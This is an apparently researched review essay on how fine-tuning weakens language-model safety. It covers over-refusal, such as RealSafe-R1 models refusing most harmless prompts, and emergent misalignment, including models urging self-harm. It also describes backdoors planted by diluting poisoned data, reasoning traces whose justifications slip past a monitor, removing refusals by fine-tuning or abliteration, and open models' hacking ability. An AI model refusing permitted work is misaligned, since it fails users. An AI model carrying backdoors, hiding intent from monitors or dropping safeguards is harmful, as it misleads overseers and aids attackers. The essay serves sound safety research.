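*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on different small sets of harmless examples. The model's average harmfulness score was 1.18 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 3.47 after fine-tuning on 100 statistical outliers from the same dataset. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples produced a similar score, 3.55. The outliers contained no harmful material, so a content filter would have passed them.

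Many of the examples first identified as outliers had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens sharply reduced refusals, although the resulting model also answered harmful requests in a word or two. Guan and colleagues attribute this to shallow safety training, because a chat model's refusals depend on the opening words of its answer, and very short answers concentrate the training on those words. Length is only part of the explanation, because outliers chosen with a correction for length did even more damage. Format may also matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to be the most harmful.

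Guo and colleagues dispute that outliers are the main cause. In their experiments, fine-tuning Llama on 100 random examples raised its attack success rate to 76.2%, and fine-tuning it on examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety still raised the rate to between 52.7% and 66.7%.

The two teams' results for random examples differ too much for scoring to explain. Guan and colleagues' model had an average score of 1.13, so at most 13% of its responses can have scored above 1, and at least 87% were safe on the same set of requests. The models and training settings also differed. The choice of data seems to decide the outcome when training is gentle, and to matter less when training is harsh enough to damage the model anyway.

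### Mixing in safety examples

One precaution is to add refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The additions prevented at most 46% of the increase in harmful responses caused by fine-tuning, and using more of them did not reliably help.

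Yong and Bach got much better results with only 50 examples. Their examples included reasoning traces that applied a written policy to the request, while the 2023 examples paired harmful instructions with refusals. The models and tests also differed, so the traces may not fully explain the difference. But *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn stock refusals quickly and lose them easily in later training, which is consistent with the weaker 2023 result.

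*AsFT* (2025) reports that two defences that rely on added safety data worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmfulness rose rapidly outside it.

### Everyday tasks on Qwen3 and Llama

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings the way practitioners do, by checking whether the model improves at its task. They trained LoRA adapters for two Llama models and two hybrid models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on school mathematics, school science, reading comprehension and 10,000 science problems with worked reasoning. They tested each model on 1,840 harmful requests after every pass over the training data.

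Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered. By the fifth pass, when the models were usually most accurate at their tasks, both 8B models were about as safe as before. Qwen3-4B had become safer, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average. A developer who stopped early to save money could therefore release a less safe model than one who finished the training.

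Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice science or yes/no questions often answered everything in that format, including harmful requests. The safety classifier Llama Guard labelled many of these single-character responses unsafe, although a single letter gives no useful help with a harmful request. Models trained on Alpaca gave full answers, but a refusal classifier and a harmful-content classifier still led to different conclusions about the same training.

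These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the choice of models suggests, because two of the four tasks required only a one-token answer. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested RL with checkable answers, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models, and found that it could improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. However, Yong and Bach found high attack success rates even in models whose reasoning training used only RL.

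### Medical models that people have released

Developers have published many medical versions of open models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 1,100 dangerous medical queries, on topics such as poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions, and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. Many of the queries sound like ordinary clinical or teaching questions. The share kept, shown below, is measured against the general model in the same family.

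| Model | Unsafe | Gives usable harmful guidance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% | 97% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% | 19.1% | 98% |

Li and colleagues present the difference in safety between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical as their clearest example of fine-tuning making a model less safe. But, as with DeepSeek's distilled models, safety was lost in training only if the developers started from the Instruct model. Only one of the medical Llama models has a name that identifies it as a fine-tuned version of the Instruct model, and it became only slightly less safe.

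For a hospital choosing a model, how unsafe the model is matters more than what made it unsafe. UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to three in five queries, and most of those answers contained guidance that someone could act on. The benchmark contains only queries that call for refusal, caution or redirection, so it can't measure whether the safer models also refuse questions that a doctor needs answered.

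*RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that ordinary LoRA training on medical exam questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers were proposing a replacement for ordinary LoRA, so they had little reason to look for settings that make ordinary LoRA safe.

### Emergent misalignment

Third parties may also train on subtly bad examples, sometimes without knowing it, such as code with security flaws or advice with dangerous mistakes. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

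Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike a loss of refusals, it can appear even when the user asks for nothing harmful. The apparent purpose of the training examples also matters. The same insecure code had little effect when Betley and colleagues presented it as educational material.

Domingues and colleagues tested how general the effect is by training LoRA add-ons for eight open models on 13 datasets, including incorrect financial advice and wrong mathematics. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If $r$ is the rate of bad behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after it, their score is

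$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r} = 1 - \frac{1 - r'}{1 - r}$$

The last fraction is the share of good behaviour kept, so the scores convert directly.

| Model | Average share kept | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 44% | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | −1.6 |
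| Gemma-4-31B | 92% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.0 |

The bad answers, not fine-tuning in general, caused these changes. Twelve of the datasets had a matching version with the same prompts and good answers, and training on those had almost no effect. Training on the bad answers changed refusal rates little, so a developer who tested only refusals could miss most of the misbehaviour.

Qwen3.8-27B may have seemed unaffected because of how it was fine-tuned. In most of its layers, LoRA changed only some of the weights and left alone the components that carry information between positions in the text. Training all the weights might affect the model more. Ministral's score may overstate the damage to safety, because the model also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, and some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than safety failures.

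Using Betley and colleagues' eight questions, Domingues and colleagues found that the original insecure-code dataset had no measurable effect on average, but their own longer test showed an increase in discrimination. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the eight questions were a good measure of how much a model had changed but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed, and they missed deception most often.

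*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports more reassuring results, with consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. It was concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. A lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

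*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that larger models are more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among models of up to 70 billion parameters. Both studies found that susceptibility varies greatly between models, so a safe result on one model is weak evidence that another is safe.

### Bad advice and reasoning traces

In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment also affects reasoning models. According to Kaplan's summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off, then switched it back on for testing. The model still gave misaligned answers. The reasoning traces before these answers often contained a harmless-sounding justification, which a model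 monitoring the traces missed. The justifications resemble self-jailbreaking, except that here the training data taught the model to give bad advice.

Chua and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model with reasoning off, and they used only datasets that were entirely correct or entirely harmful. Kaplan filled both gaps with Qwen3.5-9B, varying the share of harmful medical advice in the training data. Kaplan tested whether the model sought more resources than it needed, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests.

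With reasoning on, the model behaved as if it had trained only on correct advice until the harmful share of its training data passed three quarters, and the change was visible at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Measurements of its internal state showed the same steady change in both modes. Chua and colleagues used only harmful data, which is above the share at which Kaplan's model also failed with reasoning on, so the two results are compatible.

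Kaplan found no sign that the model was hiding bad intentions in its traces, which were about as well aligned as its answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to suppress most of the change. Replacing the trace with meaningless text seemed to suppress about half as much, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from having any trace at all.

The opposite happened with DeepSeek's R1 students, which became safer when researchers gave them an empty trace. The training data may explain the difference. The R1 students learned from long traces, whereas a dataset of medical advice mainly teaches a model what to answer, so each kind of training may reduce safety in a different mode. A third party that fine-tunes a hybrid model therefore needs to test it with reasoning on and off, especially if customers can turn reasoning off to save money.

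### Clean data and hidden backdoors

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a developer who dilutes bad training examples with good ones can make matters worse. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German, even after many extra training steps. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A new copy trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

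The clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so the student can attribute the German to either. Clean lists show the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where $L$ is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

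$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant $a$ represents the student's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and $c$ represents its resistance to linking the trait to the name. With the researchers' values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises it to about 0.76. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the idea, so the closeness to 72% does not test it.

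A similar effect occurred with misbehaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Training on these alone raised the share of unrelated questions to which Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the increase.

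The rate depended heavily on the type of clean data. It was 9.7% when general Alpaca instructions replaced the closely matched examples, and 6.0% with school mathematics, which was no higher than with the poisoned data alone. The German backdoor also needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 lists for Qwen3-8B, and did not appear when the researchers removed the names.

The effect also appeared in Gemma-3-4B, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested it in large language models, and they built the poisoned data themselves. Even so, the result undermines the common practice of testing each dataset separately and then combining the ones found harmless without testing the combination.

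## What is left when someone sets out to remove the safety training?

A company that fine-tunes a model on medical questions or code usually weakens its refusals by accident, and the damage varies widely. Someone who wants the refusals gone can train the model to comply, test it, and repeat until it does. Very few refusals survive this, so it is more useful to ask what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

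### FAR.AI's test of open and closed models

Two weeks after DeepSeek released R1's distilled models, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) described in *Illusory Safety* how they tried to remove refusals from R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three closed models. The closed models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. The researchers used StrongREJECT to measure how often each model refused and how specific and convincing its answers were when it complied.

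Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. They did not consistently refuse any type of request. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered even the request it refused most often seven times.

The starting figure for the R1 student is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the same model responded safely to only 55.3% of StrongREJECT requests. Jiang and colleagues used a different judge and also counted unsafe traces, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. The student may therefore have refused less often at the start than FAR.AI's figures imply, although either way it refused almost nothing by the end.

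A very high harmfulness score can also hide damage to the model. One altered version of the R1 student scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but the researchers read its output and found that it had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. They based their main result on another version, whose answers they had read and found mostly detailed.

Keeping the weights private and offering access only through an API did not protect the closed models. The companies mainly restricted the training data that customers could upload, and the researchers got past those restrictions where they existed. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the fine-tuned models' responses would have stopped their attacks, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones. The similar results for open and closed models in early 2025 therefore reflect the lack of a filter that the closed-model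 companies could have used but DeepSeek could not add to downloaded copies.

Murphy and colleagues recommend that if others can fine-tune a model, its developers should judge it by its "evil twin", a version with the same abilities and no refusals. OpenAI built something close to an evil twin of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025.

### Why OpenAI measured capability instead of refusal

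Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of a release from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that refusal rates describe only the model as released, and a determined attacker will not use it in that form.

One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training by OpenAI it scored above the experts. The zero reflected the model's refusals and badly understated its ability.

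OpenAI tested both kinds of malicious fine-tuning, removing refusals and raising dangerous capabilities. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training on it. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own training systems, which are probably better than those most attackers would have.

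The refusals were easy to remove. OpenAI's altered model refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Deliberative alignment made the gpt-oss models among the most resistant to jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' later comparison, but it gave almost no protection against someone who could change the weights.

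### The altered model's skill in biology and hacking

OpenAI compared its most capable altered version with o3, its own closed reasoning model, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology comparison, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts.

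| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better, as was the unaltered gpt-oss |

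The altered model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness. In further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the loss of refusals and to better use of a web browser. Neither helped much with cyberattacks, because the original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and browsing rarely found anything useful. Further training raised the score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Most of the failures were general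 ones, such as losing track of time or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded group using its own machines to search public code for flaws, but think it would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

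The open competitors received neither the malicious fine-tuning nor the same tools, so the study underestimates what they could do at their worst. The same treatment would probably have raised their scores and shrunk gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion about gpt-oss more cautious. But the underestimate also means that open models as a group were more dangerous in 2025 than the comparison shows. OpenAI also used fairly little training data and basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss, which weakens OpenAI's conclusion.

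### METR's review

OpenAI had outside experts review the method before running the final experiments. One reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results from another OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about catastrophic risk and the testing of dangerous capabilities, and only those it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or people who might benefit from someone else's resources. For example, a biology start-up could retrain the model extensively for its own work and publish the result, and someone with very little money could then start from it.

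Several recommendations concerned the test of errors in published protocols. It was the only one of four biology evaluations on which OpenAI's o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline, so METR thought it might be especially important to whether OpenAI classified a model as "High" risk. In biology, that label means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

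METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High label. OpenAI replied that it decides on the label through a holistic process. It later said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but not what they are or how it set them. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight.

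OpenAI's reassurance depends on two claims, that the altered gpt-oss is less capable than o3 and that o3 is below the High capability level. OpenAI published test scores to support the first, but outsiders cannot check the second without the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its review to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to the differences between the draft and the published paper.

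### Abliterated models and the sites that host them

Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that others have already published instead of paying for training or doing it themselves. Many of these models were made by abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusal. The technique grew out of Arditi and colleagues' discovery of a refusal direction in chat models.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, but its search terms included "roleplay", which many people use for models with no connection to refusals. The lower 2026 count therefore doesn't show a decline.

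The same study tested 20 of the modified models on requests for help with crime, election disinformation and similar harms. They complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, the modified models kept about a quarter of the unmodified models' safe responses. Hobbyists' versions evidently refuse more often than OpenAI's did, perhaps because some hobbyists never test them. Larger models were not consistently safer, since some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

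A counter-terrorism benchmark piloted in July 2026 tested 27 models with plain requests for help with terrorism. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals.

These models are easy to run, and some are popular. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that more than half of the models it studied came in a file format designed for consumer hardware. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* reports that one abliterated model with 27 billion parameters had about 216,000 downloads. The number of users could be much smaller, because one person may download a model several times, or larger, because people can share copies.

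Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model that simply never refuses has no such stated purpose, even though it will help with all three. In early October 2026 the platform removed a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that had been advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had left up several others with similar descriptions, and the company did not explain why it treated them differently. Another GLM-5.3 with its safety training removed, by the same maker as the deleted version, stayed available to users who accepted certain conditions. The maker says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

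In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads of models with their safety training removed. Platforms could therefore make these models harder to find by removing a few popular accounts, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

### Is removable safety training worth having?

Murphy and colleagues argue that risk assessments should treat refusal as illusory and assume the model will help with anything it can do. They also worry that apparent safety leads people to underestimate the danger and take more risks. The evidence supports them when the attacker is determined. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for the much newer GLM-5.3. Both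 sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's seven-figure budget, most of which would go toward making a model better at dangerous work.

The argument for keeping refusals is that they still affect people who don't try to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open models as much easier to remove than those on closed ones, but adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do it. Skill matters less when ready-made versions are available, since one competent person can remove the safeguards for thousands of others. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing this and distributing such models on a mass scale.

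People also have to seek out a model whose safety training has been removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to models on other companies' machines. Someone who uses an open model through such a service, or through an app built on one, will therefore usually get whatever safety training the model's developer provided.

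Safety training can slow down people who act on impulse, and it seems to work best against those who say openly what they want and make no effort to get around refusals. In the counter-terrorism pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research.

Safety training also protects people who mean no harm. Someone who asks a medical model about mixing drugs may be the only person in danger, and has no reason to look for a version that gives worse advice. The medical Llama that gave unsafe answers to three in five dangerous queries would be a bad product even if nobody used it to cause harm.

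Others see removing refusals as a benefit. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for it, calls safety training censorship and told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine". Security researchers sometimes need help with tasks that cautious models refuse. Andrew Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker about feeling "a bit torn" over whether platforms should allow models altered this way.

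A developer can consistently count refusals as a protection for ordinary users and ignore them when estimating what a terrorist or a criminal group could do. It is a mistake to cite refusal rates as evidence that a powerful model is safe to release, or to leave out safety training because attackers will remove it anyway.

### How marginal risk works

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on marginal risk, the additional harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models allow. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them.

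This standard has a weakness that the study itself points out. Let $C_{n-1}$ be the best score of any open model on some dangerous task before the $n$th release, and $c_n$ the score of the new model. The marginal increase is

$$m_n = \max(0,\; c_n - C_{n-1})$$

and after $N$ releases the best available score is

$$C_N = C_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n$$

If ten successive releases each add 3 points, attackers get a model 30 points better, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk added by their own release.

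The result also depends on what counts as existing technology. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models and with a closed model that the public could use. A closed model that only a few trusted organisations can use is a different case, because an open model that matches it gives attackers a capability they could not get before.

### Does the 2025 reassurance still hold?

For cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that it does not. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

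Anthropic then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted since April to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk reports that on ExploitBench, which CAISI also used, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain that difference. Vonk also reports that on 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

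In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions, Stokel-Walker reports. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Z.ai's delay suggests that Z.ai also took the model's hacking ability seriously.

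In 2025, every model OpenAI tested failed its simulated network tests without hints, so losing refusals mattered little because the models couldn't do anything very dangerous. A year later, an open model could do work that its closest open predecessor could not. By OpenAI's standard, GLM-5.3 added a real risk beyond that of existing open models when Z.ai released it. An equally capable open model released a month later would have added very little, because GLM-5.3 was already available.

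Removing refusals adds less to the risk in cybersecurity than these figures might suggest. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks when the wording was not malicious, and gpt-oss refused nothing in OpenAI's tests. An attacker who can phrase the job as ordinary technical work may have little need for a model with its refusals removed. Refusals hide much more of a model's ability in biology, as gpt-oss's score of zero showed.

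The 2025 reassurance about biology looks out of date for a different reason. Open models have probably passed the general level of ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that OpenAI had treated as High risk in biology since July 2025, although general ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected progress like this, and warned that even small open models might reach High if it continued at the same pace.

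Whether more capable open models have caused much more harm is a separate question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert had pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures then followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, industry-wide change in how companies maintain software. The rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because defenders who find and report flaws add to the count as much as attackers do.

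Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) accepts that attackers can strip the safety training from an open model and train it further for their own purposes, but still wants American companies to release more open models. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before anyone else sees it, and that AI has been able to write convincing scams for years without transforming crime. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models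 from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening security.

These arguments work best where defenders can act quickly. A browser developer can send a fix to most users within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take years to replace it. Saxe's comparison also has no obvious equivalent in biology, where nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen the way a developer patches software.

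The time available to defenders is also shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months, during which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They then had to fix these before attackers with GLM-5.3 found the same ones.

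## Can lost safety be restored, and at what cost?

If reasoning training weakens a model's refusals, developers can train the model again on safety examples, and the refusals usually come back. Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples, while the China Unicom team used about 50,000 to repair DeepSeek's distilled models. The repair may damage the reasoning ability that the earlier training produced.

### The safety tax

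Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They describe building a reasoning model in two stages, reasoning training followed by safety training. They used existing reasoning models, mainly s1.1-32B, for the first stage, then fine-tuned each one for five passes over 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. In the DirectRefusal examples, every refusal follows the same trace, "I should not answer this question!" The other examples came from Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain dataset and have long traces that explain why a request is harmful.

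They then put 1,000 harmful questions from a dataset called BeaverTails to each model, and averaged its accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

| Model | Harmful responses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (Qwen 32B Instruct) | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer than its parent, but it lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful responses almost twice as often as the parent.

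SafeChain's effects differed between models. DeepSeek's 32B student lost only one point on GPQA, which is two questions out of 198, and its harmful responses fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer (29.5% harmful before, 30.5% after).

Some of the harm in these figures is trivial. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for "the f word" in Spanish. s1.1-32B gives the word, but after SafeChain training it wrongly answers that Spanish has no such word. The judge marks both answers as hate speech. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to safety training with RL.

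### RealSafe-R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, report a much smaller loss. They noticed that R1 often points out the danger of a request in its trace and then complies anyway, so they had R1 write the training examples under instructions to refuse. They considered giving R1 written safety policies, but it sometimes got around them by placing an unsafe request in a more lenient category. Instead, they used clearly unacceptable requests and told R1 to look for illegal or unethical content and refuse explicitly if it was obvious. After discarding responses without a clear refusal, they had 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's students with one pass over these examples.

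All five models then scored 0.00 on StrongREJECT's plain requests, where 1 means full compliance. The table also gives their scores under the automated PAIR attack and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that they refused outright. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests, GPQA, and LiveCodeBench.

| R1 student | Reasoning | Score under PAIR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
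| Qwen 1.5B | 40.8% → 38.8% | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 59.5% → 58.5% | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| Llama 8B | 55.4% → 54.6% | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 68.0% → 69.1% | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0% → 69.9% | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% |

The paper's own averages rise for four of the five models because they include TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test on which every model improved. Without it, accuracy falls by only 0.7 points on average.

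The models instead became more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The 7B model refused 88.8% of harmless prompts and 98.0% of unsafe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them, although Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight. In one case of over-refusal, the 32B model refused to explain how best to "execute" a risky plan. The researchers suspect the models over-refuse because the training data lacked harmless requests.

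### STAR-1

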